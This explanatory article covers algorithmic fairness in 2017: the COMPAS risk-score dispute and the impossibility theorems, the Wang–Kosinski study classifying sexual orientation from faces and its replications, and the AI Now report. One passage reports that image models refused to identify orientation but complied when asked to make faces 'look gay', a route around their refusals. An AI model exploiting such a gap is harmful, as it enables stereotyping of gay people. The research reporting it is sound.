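# AI ethics and algorithmic fairness in 2017: the impossibility theorems, the "gaydar" study, AI Now, the Montreal Declaration and NIPS

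## The COMPAS dispute and the fairness impossibility theorems

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated predictions and decisions treat different groups of people, and what would make that treatment fair. It draws on computer science, statistics, law and moral philosophy. Much of the modern field took shape in 2017. That year, two theorems about risk scores appeared in print, a study of faces and sexual orientation caused a public controversy, a research institute on the social effects of AI opened, and Montreal began consulting citizens on a declaration of principles. In December, NIPS, the largest conference in machine learning, included a tutorial and a keynote on fairness.

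The theorems grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score that its maker, Northpointe, sold to US courts. The score estimates how likely a person is to commit a new offence within two years. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software turns their answers into a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to help decide which defendants to hold in jail before trial.

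### ProPublica's finding and Northpointe's reply

On 23 May 2016 ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a news investigation, reported that COMPAS made about as many mistakes with black defendants as with white ones, but mistakes of a very different kind. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the method. Through a public records request the reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. They kept the pretrial cases, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a recidivist. Medium and high scores together counted as "higher risk". For the black and white defendants with two years of records, the results were these:

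| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted property whom the score wrongly flags as having it. For black defendants, it was 805 of the 1,795 who had no new arrest. The false negative rate is the share of people with the property whom the score fails to flag. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score, while white defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than their black counterparts to have a lower-risk score.

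Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique based on positive predictive value, the last row of the table. This is the share of flagged people who truly have the property, and it was about the same for both groups. A score has predictive parity when this share is equal across groups at a given cutoff. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected ProPublica's conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They argued that COMPAS passed the test their field normally applies, because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

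ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered the company's other complaints one by one. Northpointe objected to lumping medium scores in with high ones. ProPublica replied that counting only high scores made the gap worse, because black defendants with no new arrest were then three times as likely as white ones to be labeled high risk. Another of its replies was weaker. ProPublica found that a higher-risk score raises the odds of a new arrest more for white defendants, and concluded that a white defendant with such a score is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. That does not follow, because the two groups start from different odds. In ProPublica's own table, black defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with such scores, 63% against 59%.

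Both sides mostly read the same table correctly, but one started from the labels and the other from the outcomes. A judge who sees a label wants to know how often people with that label reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting the wrong label. In its reply to the company, ProPublica quoted an expert who said the score might be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" and still biased from the defendant's.

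### Two lines that meet only at perfect prediction

ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported on 30 December 2016 that four groups of researchers, working separately, had concluded that no score could satisfy both fairness criteria as long as one group had more new arrests than the other. One of the researchers, the Cornell computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, had hoped to repair COMPAS but ended up proving that nobody can. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) posted the proof in September 2016 as *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* and published it in 2017 in the proceedings of the conference Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science.

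They set three conditions for a score that works as a probability. Calibration within groups means that among people with a score of 40%, for example, about 40% have the predicted property, whichever group they belong to. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who do not have it. The two balance conditions extend equal false negative and false positive rates from yes-or-no predictions to graded scores.

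The short form of the proof needs only school algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, also called prevalence, which is the share of the group that truly has the property. Take all the people in the group with one particular score. By calibration, their scores add up to the number of them who have the property. The same then goes for the whole group, so the group's average score is p. Now write x for the average score of people without the property and y for the average score of people with it:

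(1 − p)x + py = p

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so a single pair of numbers has to solve this equation for both base rates at once. With base rates of 50% and 40%:

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4

The 50% group gives y = 1 − x. Substituting that into the equation for the 40% group leaves 0.2x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone without the property scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1, which is perfect prediction. The same is true for any two different base rates, because each equation is a line through the point x = 0, y = 1 with a slope that depends on the base rate, and two lines with different slopes cross only once. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and the conflict disappears, but the only score then guaranteed to meet the fairness conditions is a useless one that gives everybody the base rate.

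A score can meet all three conditions to within a small error only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal, and the approximation becomes exact as the error shrinks to zero. When base rates differ, calibration also rules out statistical parity, which requires that the same share of each group be flagged (or, for scores, that both groups have the same average), because calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate.

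### Chouldechova's identity

Courts tend to act on labels such as "high risk", and the impossibility result can be proved more directly for labels. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers a score with a cutoff above which a defendant counts as high risk. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, posted the first preprint in October 2016, revised it in February 2017 and published the article in the journal *Big Data* in June 2017.

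Take a group of N people with base rate p. There are pN people with the property, and the score catches pN(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If a share PPV of all flagged people are correct catches, then for every correct catch there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongful flags. Multiply the two, divide by the (1 − p)N people who lack the property, and the result is the false positive rate:

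FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and in both the score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4. In the group with a base rate of 50%, 500 people have the property and the score correctly flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the score also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people without the property, a false positive rate of 40%. In the group with a base rate of 40%, it correctly flags 240 of 400 and wrongly flags 160 of 600, a false positive rate of about 27%. People without the property are therefore more likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate, even though the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups.

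Chouldechova used ProPublica's data on 6,150 black and white defendants, whose base rates were 51% and 39% respectively. Because these rates differed and COMPAS had approximate predictive parity at every cutoff of 4 or higher, it had to violate error rate balance, which requires both false positive rates and false negative rates to be equal across groups. The violation also occurred at a cutoff of 7, which some of ProPublica's critics preferred. In deriving this result in the October preprint, Chouldechova wrongly took calibration to guarantee predictive parity, but withdrew the claim in the February revision. Scores can be perfectly calibrated for two groups, but if one group's flagged members mostly scored 5 and the other's mostly scored 10, a flag will not be equally reliable in both.

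A designer who cannot have everything can still choose what to lose:

- Keep PPV and the false positive rates equal, and let the false negative rates differ. To bring black defendants' false positive rate down to the white level with a PPV of 59% in both groups, their false negative rate would have to go from 28% to about 70%. The score would then miss most of the black defendants who go on to reoffend.
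- Keep PPV and the false negative rates equal, and let the false positive rates differ. If both groups had the white false negative rate of 48%, the false positive rates would be 38% and 23%.
- Equalise both error rates and let PPV differ, for instance with a separate cutoff for each group.

Chouldechova thinks unequal PPV may be the best of these, at least in some cases. ProPublica reported that when she tried it on the Broward data, PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants. Northpointe's complaint would then have had some force, since a flag would be stronger evidence of reoffending for a black defendant than for a white one.

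Error rates matter to her because of the penalty that follows the label. In her model a low-risk defendant gets the minimum penalty, t_min, and a high-risk defendant the maximum, t_max. (Formula 3.1 in the February preprint swaps the two; the October version and the proofs have them the right way round.) Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty for black defendants then exceeds that for white defendants by (t_max − t_min)(FPR_b − FPR_w). Among people who do, the difference is (t_max − t_min)(FNR_w − FNR_b). With ProPublica's error rates and a range of zero to twelve months, black defendants would serve on average roughly two and a half months more than white defendants, both among those who reoffend and among those who do not.

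Criminal history explains part of the gap. Without adjustment, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants who did not reoffend as for white defendants who did not. After adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high. The model assumes that a high score leads to punishment. Where it leads to extra help instead, as US federal courts intend with their own post-conviction score, a false positive means extra help for someone who would not have reoffended.

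### Which criterion should give way

Neither theorem settles this, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend an answer. They do point out that their result isn't specific to computers. The proof uses only the scores and the outcomes, not the method that produced the scores, so judges who estimate risk from experience and instinct face the same conflict. Chouldechova's identity also applies to human decisions, because it is arithmetic on a table of decisions and outcomes. Replacing the algorithm with a person may be a good idea for other reasons, but it would not remove the conflict.

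*Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, which Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues presented at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2017, made that year's most developed case for giving up equal error rates. They treat bail as a problem of maximising public safety. Detaining someone prevents a violent crime with some probability r and has a fixed cost c, so detention is worth it exactly when r is greater than c. That gives the same threshold for every race. The best rule with equal false positive rates, or with statistical parity, generally needs a different threshold for each race. Some black defendants would then go free while equally risky white defendants stay in jail, and US courts would probably subject such a rule to strict scrutiny, their most demanding test.

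To estimate how fairness constraints affect public safety, they trained their own risk model on 3,377 Broward defendants and compared rules that each detain 30% of them. Requiring equal false positive rates raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7% compared with using a single risk threshold for everyone, and 14% of the people it detained would have been released under the single threshold. For statistical parity, the corresponding figures were 9% and 17%. But the single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who committed no violent crime afterwards, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones.

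The 7% represents fewer people than it might suggest. ProPublica's violence sample contained 652 violent recidivists of all races, so 7% is at most about 46 people. Their violent crimes must still be weighed against the jailing of people who would have committed no crime. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge, the calculation also leaves out long-term effects and treats every detention as equally harmful, though jailing the only carer of small children may do more harm than jailing someone without any.

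They also show that calibration is easy to abuse, so they don't simply side with Northpointe either. Suppose 20% of black and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. A malicious designer could carefully sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but give every white defendant a risk of 20%. The scores would be calibrated and the threshold would be the same for everyone, but the court would never detain a white defendant. Equal base rates therefore don't rule out this kind of abuse.

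The two camps seem to disagree about which people count as being in the same position. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compare people with the same estimated risk, while ProPublica compares people who go on to behave in the same way. A judge at a bail hearing can know only the estimate, which is an argument for the single threshold, but a good one only if the estimate is good.

### Arrests are not crimes

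All of these numbers count new arrests, but the courts are concerned with new crimes. Chouldechova calls this a key limitation of her analysis. According to FBI figures she cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people in the "no new arrest" rows may have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from differences in policing, and a score calibrated for arrests is miscalibrated for crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues raise the same worry about heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods. They think it matters less for violent crime, where the racial make-up of arrests is in line with what victims report, which is one advantage of their choice of outcome over ProPublica's.

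Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in how ProPublica had applied its cutoff for screening dates. Correcting it lowers the two-year recidivism rate in the data from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds, but the predictive values, which were Northpointe's evidence, do change.

None of this affects the mathematics, which holds for any outcome, including true offences. But the size of the conflict between the fairness criteria depends on the base rates, and the true rates might be closer together or further apart than the measured ones.

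### How tightly the theorems bind

The impossibility may matter little in practice if small departures from exact parity are enough to avoid it. Chouldechova had already noticed that letting PPV differ slightly between groups allows a wide range of error rates. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) takes this further with experiments on five real datasets. Many models satisfy parity of false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV together if small differences between groups are tolerated, even when base rates differ moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites such empirical work to support the view that the impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs in practice.

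In Broward County, the base rates for black and white defendants differed by 12 points. If the error rates are exactly equal, PPV has to differ by about 11 points. But the imbalance can also be spread across all three measures. Suppose black defendants have a false positive rate of 35%, a false negative rate of 40% and a PPV of 64%, and white defendants have 30%, 35% and 58%. These figures satisfy Chouldechova's identity in both groups, and no gap is larger than six points. For COMPAS, the gaps in error rates were about 20 points. The theorems therefore explain why COMPAS had to have some imbalance, but they do not justify its size. Whether a real model could reach the figures in this example depends on the data, and deciding if a six-point gap is tolerable for people facing jail requires a judgment outside mathematics.

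However, Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that the allowed gaps must add up to at least the base-rate gap multiplied by the score's average error. Allowing small gaps therefore helps a lot when the score is accurate or the groups have similar base rates, but helps less when the score is a weak predictor. COMPAS was fairly weak. By ProPublica's estimate, it ranked a random defendant who reoffended above a random one who did not about 64% of the time.

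The title of Smola and Smola's paper refers to a broader result. If the groups' data differ at all, a model that satisfies any finite list of fairness criteria will violate some other criterion, even when base rates are equal. The proof represents the difference between the groups as a direction in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion tests one direction, so a finite list always leaves some untested. The result is correct but perhaps less alarming than it sounds, since "criterion" here covers any comparison of averages between the groups, and most such comparisons have no moral importance. Smola and Smola also credit forgotten work that preceded the 2017 theorems. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers on educational and employment tests proved that several definitions of fairness could not hold together.

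Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, question the assumption in both theorems that base rates are given. People respond to incentives, and an institution can change those incentives. In their model, the institution equalises the error rates by adding some randomness to its decisions, then adjusts the rewards or penalties for each group until both groups behave alike. This makes base rates equal and removes the conflict, but the same decision may then carry different consequences for different groups. That may be acceptable for a fine that scales with income, but a prison sentence that scales with race would surely meet the same constitutional objection as race-specific thresholds, so this looks like a poor solution for COMPAS.

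The group criteria are difficult to apply to general-purpose language models. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) points out that researchers developed these criteria for systems with structured data and a specific use, such as predicting loan defaults or recidivism. A general-purpose model serves many populations and uses with different requirements. A product may also combine several models, and fairness in each does not guarantee fairness in the product. The theorems still apply if a bank uses a language model to score loan applicants, since neither proof depends on where a score comes from. But for open-ended answers to millions of different questions, there is usually no agreed outcome to compare the answers with, and without one, base rates and false positive rates cannot be calculated.

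## The Wang–Kosinski study of faces and sexual orientation

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University compared their predictions of sexual orientation with the sex of the partner that people on a dating website said they were looking for, whereas the COMPAS analyses had compared predictions with new arrests. Their study, first posted as *Deep neural networks can detect sexual orientation from faces*, caused an uproar in September 2017, when *The Economist* reported it. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published it in 2018. The study's claim that facial recognition threatens the privacy of gay people has held up much better than its claim that gay and straight faces differ in a way that fits a theory about hormones before birth.

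### How the classifier worked

The researchers downloaded photographs from public profiles on a US dating website. Software called Face++ located the faces, and the researchers discarded photographs that showed several people or a face that was unclear or turned away. Crowdworkers then removed anyone they judged not to look adult and white. According to KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication*, this left 35,326 photographs of 14,776 people, half of them gay and half straight.

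Wang and Kosinski used an existing neural network, VGG-Face, rather than training their own. Researchers at Oxford had built it to recognise individuals, and it turns a face into 4,096 numbers. Wang and Kosinski compressed these to 500 and fitted a logistic regression, a formula that gives each number a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability that the person is gay. They fitted separate regressions for men and women and tested them on photographs they had left out of the fitting. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the deep-learning teaching group fast.ai, noted that his introductory course teaches this technique first.

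With one photograph per person, the classifier scored 81% for men and 71% for women. (The 71% is from the published abstract; an early version has 74%.) With five photographs, it scored 91% and 83%. Human judges scored 61% for men and 54% for women. Howard pointed out that the comparison with humans was not quite fair, because the judges had no chance to study labelled examples first, while the regression had thousands.

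### What 81% means

These percentages are AUC ("area under the curve") scores, not the share of people whom the classifier labels correctly. If you pick one gay man and one straight man at random from the sample, there is an 81% chance that the gay man has the higher score. COMPAS had an AUC of about 64%, and a coin flip gets 50%. The researchers called the measure "accuracy", which Howard considered quite misleading.

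To label anyone, a user of the classifier has to choose a cutoff. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 81% means that a cutoff halfway between them classifies about 73% of each group correctly. When few people are gay, even a more accurate test can be wrong about most of the people it flags as gay. Suppose a test is 80% accurate in each group and someone uses it on 1,000 people, 50 of whom are gay. It flags 40 of the gay people, but also 190 of the 950 straight people. Only 17% of the 230 people it flags are gay, a figure known as the positive predictive value. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, do the same calculation for a test that is 90% accurate in a population that is 4% gay, and get 27%.

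In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang answer that a user can select just the men with the highest scores. They imagine 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a classifier with an AUC of 91%. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay. Of the top 30, 23 are gay, and of the top ten, nine. This example shows that a low base rate doesn't make the classifier harmless. But selecting only the top ten misses 61 of the 70 gay men, and the example assumes five photographs of each man.

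Kosinski and Wang and their critics also misread the accuracy figures. The 91% is an AUC, which can't be compared with a share of correct labels. Yet Kosinski and Wang concede the objection that calling everybody straight would be right about 93% of the time, and so beat 91%. GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, two large US gay rights organisations, were wrong to take the 81% to mean that nearly 20% of straight men could be identified as gay, because that share depends on the cutoff.

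### The hormone explanation

According to the prenatal hormone theory, gay men were exposed to too few androgens, a group of male hormones, before birth, and lesbians to too many. Wang and Kosinski inferred from this theory that gay men would have more feminine faces and lesbians more masculine ones. They averaged the faces of the people their classifier rated most likely to be gay. The average man's face had a narrower jaw, longer nose and larger forehead than the straight average, and the average woman's had a larger jaw and smaller forehead. They also built a second classifier that used only the positions of points on the face. With only the face's outline, which people can't easily change, it had an AUC of 75% for men and 63% for women.

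According to *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Wang and Kosinski measured femininity by training another network to tell men from women and using its estimate of how likely a face was to be female. Such a network may well respond to makeup and smiles in addition to jaw shape.

Wang and Kosinski wrote in their 2017 preprint that the results "provide strong support" for the prenatal hormone theory of sexual orientation. By 2022 they wrote that they had never designed the study to explore the theory, and that the results' agreement with it was instead evidence that the classifier was valid. But they also take the theory to predict gender-atypical preferences. Lesbians wearing less eye makeup would then fit the theory as well as lesbians having larger jaws, so agreement with it can't show whether the classifier relied on makeup or jaw size.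 Gelman and colleagues accept the classification results but conclude that the data provide no evidence about the origins of sexual orientation.

### The first reactions

In a joint press release on 8 September 2017, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign called the study "junk science". They objected that everyone in the sample was white and openly looking for partners online, that the study left out bisexual people, and that the classifier relied on superficial features, and they called the research dangerous. The LGBTQ Institute's *LGBT groups denounce 'dangerous' AI that uses your face to guess sexuality* quotes Ashland Johnson of the Human Rights Campaign, who asked readers to imagine a "brutal regime" using the research to find and persecute people.

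Kosinski and Wang replied that a narrow sample does not invalidate a result about that sample, and that they had used only public data and widely available tools in order to warn people. They also accused the organisations of contradicting themselves, since a technology that cannot detect gay people would be no use for persecuting them. I don't think that last argument works, because a government can persecute people using an inaccurate test, and its victims would include straight people whom the test wrongly identified as gay.

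The American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, reviewed the paper again after the journal had accepted it. Because the photographs were sensitive, the association checked the documents behind the ethical approval from Stanford's review board. KQED reported on 19 September that the study had passed. The check concerned ethics and did not settle the scientific dispute.

Howard faulted both the study and its critics. The sociologist Greggor Mattson had summed up his response as "AI Can't Tell if You're Gay", which Howard thought was irresponsible because the study gave some indication that it can. But he thought the study supported only the weak claim that a neural network can sometimes tell gay users of a dating website from straight ones by their photographs. The study's test on Facebook photographs added little, because it compared gay men from Facebook, who had liked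 pages such as "I love being gay", with straight men from the dating website. Any difference between the two websites could therefore have helped the classifier.

### Grooming, glasses and camera angle

*Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, by the Google researchers Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell and the Princeton psychologist Todorov, gave the most detailed alternative explanation. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women. Gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them. Among men under 31, those attracted to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache and 39% more likely to work outdoors. Outdoor work could explain why the average straight male face had darker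 skin, which Wang and Kosinski had suggested was due to testosterone.

They then tried guessing which of two women was the lesbian, the task that the AUC describes. Picking the taller woman was right 51% of the time. Going by eyeshadow alone was right 63% of the time, and using seven questions about makeup, hair, glasses and outdoor work raised that to 70%, about as good as the classifier's 71% from one photograph. They gave no such figure for men, for whom the classifier did better.

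Agüera y Arcas and colleagues inferred camera angle from the average faces, since the survey did not cover it. The nostrils are more visible in straight men than in gay men, and in lesbians than in straight women. A photograph taken from below shows more of the nostrils and also makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller. If straight men tend to hold the camera lower, their jaws will look bigger in photographs even if they aren't.

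Wang and Kosinski had argued that VGG-Face concentrates on fixed features, because its purpose is to recognise the same person in different photographs. But Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, found that a classifier using its output could tell happy faces from neutral ones 92% of the time, so the network does keep information about expression. This evidence shows that makeup and camera angle were available to the 2017 classifier as cues and could have been enough, at least for women, but it doesn't prove that the classifier used them.

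### The replications

In *A Replication Study*, a master's dissertation at the University of Pretoria that appeared online in 2019, Leuner (2018) repeated the experiment with 20,910 new photographs of 10,372 people from several countries. He also added his own test, in which he shrank each photograph to a five-by-five grid of coloured squares, leaving no information about the shape of the nose or jaw.

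| AUC | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski, one photograph | 81% | 71% |
| Wang and Kosinski, three photographs | 88% | 76% |
| Leuner, one photograph | 68% | 77% |
| Leuner, three photographs | 78% | 88% |
| Leuner, facial measurements only, one photograph | 62% | 72% |
| Leuner, 25 coloured squares, one photograph | 63% | 72% |

The 25 squares predicted sexual orientation as well as the facial measurements did. The outline of the face, which was central to Wang and Kosinski's argument about biology, was among the weakest predictors.

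Some of Leuner's results go against the grooming explanation. The network still scored 67% for men when equal shares of gay and straight men had facial hair, and also when equal shares wore glasses. Head angle was only weakly linked to orientation, although Leuner had already removed photographs with steep angles and tested each angle separately. In a test with only three people, he also ran the classifiers on photographs that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had taken of themselves in stereotypically gay and straight styles, and the predictions did not change with the style.

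A bigger problem is where the photographs came from. Leuner's first website had too few gay users, so he added one website for gay men and one for gay women. Those two websites supplied about nine in ten of the photographs of gay users he downloaded, and none of the photographs of straight users. A classifier could therefore do well partly by recognising how each website compresses its images, as Leuner mentions.

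In the second replication, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, Dawei Wang (2022) found that gay people on a dating website were more likely to wear glasses and that gay men uploaded brighter images. When he masked the photographs so that only a thin border of background remained, the border still predicted orientation well above chance. Three numbers alone, the brightness of the red, green and blue in the image, also predicted it well above chance.

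Both replications support the privacy claim. Dawei Wang's results make it more worrying, because they suggest that blurring or masking a face would not protect anyone. The same results don't support the hormone claim, because a strip of background contains no information about the shape of a person's jaw.

The original figures are in some doubt too. Gelman's *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (2024) describes an anonymous reanalysis of the data that Wang and Kosinski shared. Wang and Kosinski's selection procedure includes a random step, so the reanalysts ran it 5 million times on reshuffled data. It never produced the 3,947 gay men and 3,441 lesbians in the published table. The lowest counts were 3,994 and 3,760. After the reanalysts reshuffled a later version of the data, every AUC was below 57%. Gelman had not checked the work. The shared files also differ from the originals, because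 Wang and Kosinski removed some variables and added a little noise, and an AUC so close to chance might mean that the reshuffling separated the faces from their labels. Unless someone settles this, the exact figures of 81% and 71% deserve less trust than the general finding, which doesn't depend on these files.

How the classifier works also affects whose privacy is at risk. The people most in danger are those who hide their orientation, but the gay people in these studies were openly looking for partners. If the signal comes from choices that openly gay people make about how to present themselves, it may be much weaker in people who hide their orientation. Kosinski and Wang respond that many grooming choices are unconscious. That may be true, but neither their study nor the replications tested it.

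### Physiognomy and the law

Many critics saw the study as a return to physiognomy, the practice of reading character from faces. In the nineteenth century Cesare Lombroso claimed to recognise criminals by their features, and the Nazis later used facial measurements to classify people by race. Kosinski encouraged the comparison by predicting that algorithms would soon read intelligence, political views and criminal inclinations from faces. Kosinski and Wang call physiognomy unscientific and racist, but argue that some of its claims may still be true, "perhaps by mere accident", since people guess traits from faces slightly better than chance. But when people choose their own photographs, a better-than-chance guess may reflect their clothes, lighting or haircut, whereas physiognomists claimed that character shows in the face itself.

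Standardised photographs test that better. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation*, used expressionless faces and reported that political orientation remained predictable after controlling for demographics and self-presentation. The hormone claim would have needed a similar design. Other researchers now make weaker claims. The model in *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) predicts personality from faces, but its developers say that it captures the impression a face makes on others, not the person's actual personality, and warn against using it for important decisions.

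*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested image models from OpenAI and Google. Both refused requests to identify whether a person in a photograph was gay. But when the researchers asked them to make a face "look gay" or "look straight", Google's model almost always did so, and OpenAI's did so for 70% to 83% of requests, depending on the set of faces. A separate classifier could then tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones 83% to 88% of the time. All the original faces were AI-generated, so there was no real sexual orientation to detect, and a classifier can evidently score this well on stereotypes alone.

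Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned companies and public bodies from selling or using AI systems that categorise individuals from biometric data, such as their faces, to infer their sexual orientation. The ban also covers inferring race, political opinions, religious beliefs and trade union membership, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets, and the Act does not apply to systems built purely for scientific research. A repeat of the 2017 study would therefore probably be legal under the Act, though data protection law would still apply. Redrawing a face to look gay also seems to fall outside the ban, because it doesn't assign a real person to a category.

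The ban depends on what a system is for, so regulators don't have to decide whether it detects bone structure, eyeshadow or nothing. But it offers little protection where the danger is greatest, because governments that criminalise same-sex activity are unlikely to ban themselves from using such systems. Datta and colleagues count 66 countries that criminalise it, six of which can impose the death penalty.

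## The AI Now report and the Montreal Declaration consultation

In autumn 2017, two projects considered what the people who build and use AI systems should have to do, a question that the fairness theorems and the face study don't settle. The AI Now Institute in New York had experts review the research and make recommendations. A university in Montreal published draft principles and asked the public to improve them.

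### From the White House to New York University

Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group, founded AI Now. In July 2016 they chaired a symposium with two offices of the Obama White House on the near-term social and economic effects of AI. They held the second at the MIT Media Lab in July 2017. In their opening talk, printed in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017), they complained that the White House, under a new president, had stopped working on AI policy. They then announced a research institute, with the American Civil Liberties Union as its first partner.

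The AI Now Institute published its report on 18 October and opened at New York University on 15 November. According to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, six of the university's schools supported the institute, and it was the first AI research institute founded and led by women.

### A year of research in four areas

Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017), in *AI Now 2017 Report*, reviewed the previous year's research. Crawford and Whittaker were among the co-authors.

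- **Labour and automation.** The authors thought that software for managing workers deserved more attention, alongside the familiar worry about robots replacing them. Uber drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a ride and could not see its destination, so they could not avoid short, unprofitable trips. Uber also messaged drivers who were close to an earnings target when it wanted to keep them on the road.
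- **Bias and inclusion.** Bias can come from unrepresentative data, from the people who label it, or from the narrow group of people who design the systems. One study found that PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will happen, would have sent more police to neighbourhoods of colour in Oakland. (Crawford gave her own account of bias at NIPS that December.)
- **Rights and liberties.** Here the concern was governments' growing reliance on private companies. Palantir was building a platform that would let US immigration agents search people's family relationships, phone records and biometric traits. Axon, the maker of the Taser, was offering police departments free body cameras and planned to analyse the footage with AI.
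- **Ethics and governance.** This part covered autonomous weapons and the many new codes of ethics for AI, which the authors considered too weak.

The AI Now report sometimes misstates its sources. According to its summary, about a third of tasks could be automated "for the majority of workers", but the McKinsey estimate behind this was for about 60% of occupations, which need not employ 60% of workers. The report also states that doctors overdiagnose diabetes in African Americans with sickle cell anaemia. The article it cites, by Lacy and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*, instead found that a common blood test gives low readings in African Americans with sickle cell trait, so doctors may miss diabetes. Neither mistake undermines the recommendations.

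### The ten recommendations

The first recommendation was that core public agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, should stop using "black box" systems. The term usually means a system whose workings outsiders can't inspect. Campolo and colleagues included any system, bought or built by the agency, that nobody had reviewed or validated. At a minimum, they wanted such systems to be open to public auditing, testing and review. On that reading, the technique matters less than the secrecy, so a simple points system would fail if its vendor hid the formula, while a neural network might pass if outsiders could test it properly.

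Their main reason was due process, which includes a person's right to contest a government decision. Crawford and Whittaker had told the symposium about a Texas judge who ruled in May 2017 that teachers could challenge algorithmic rankings of their performance on due process grounds. A teacher can hardly show that a ranking is wrong without knowing how the software produced it. Auditors can test for group bias without that knowledge, as ProPublica did when it measured the error rates of COMPAS from scores and arrest records. An agency could therefore publish enough for a fairness audit and still leave individuals unable to contest their scores. The recommendation would have been clearer if it had asked separately for the data needed for audits and for an explanation of how the software produces each score.

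In a press release from the AI Now Institute (2017), Whittaker wanted agencies to stop "until we have methods for ensuring basic safety and fairness", which is a moratorium rather than a permanent ban. The drawback is that an agency that drops a risk score goes back to human judgment, which may be just as biased and is often harder to audit. But an agency can only know whether its software is better than its staff if somebody has tested the software, so this objection doesn't undermine the demand for testing.

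Companies got a milder set of demands:

- **Testing before release.** Companies should run rigorous trials for bias and error, then publish the methods and assumptions along with the results, and update them with each new version. The press release acknowledged that standard methods for such tests did not yet exist. The impossibility theorems add another difficulty, since a company has to choose which kind of error to equalise. Publishing the assumptions would at least let others see the choice.
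- **Monitoring after release.** A system can pass its trials and still fail in a situation that its designers did not foresee. Campolo and colleagues gave the example of navigation apps that send some drivers on indirect routes to spread traffic. The app cannot tell that one of those drivers is rushing to hospital. They wanted companies to keep watching how a system affects different communities, and to give priority to the experiences of marginalised groups when the stakes are high.
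- **The origin of datasets.** Developers tend to use whatever data is cheap and available. OpenAI, for instance, had trained a model on a year of messages from the discussion site Reddit, whose users are not typical even of internet users. The authors called for standards to record where a dataset came from, how its makers developed it and who used it later. They also wanted social scientists to examine datasets already in use.

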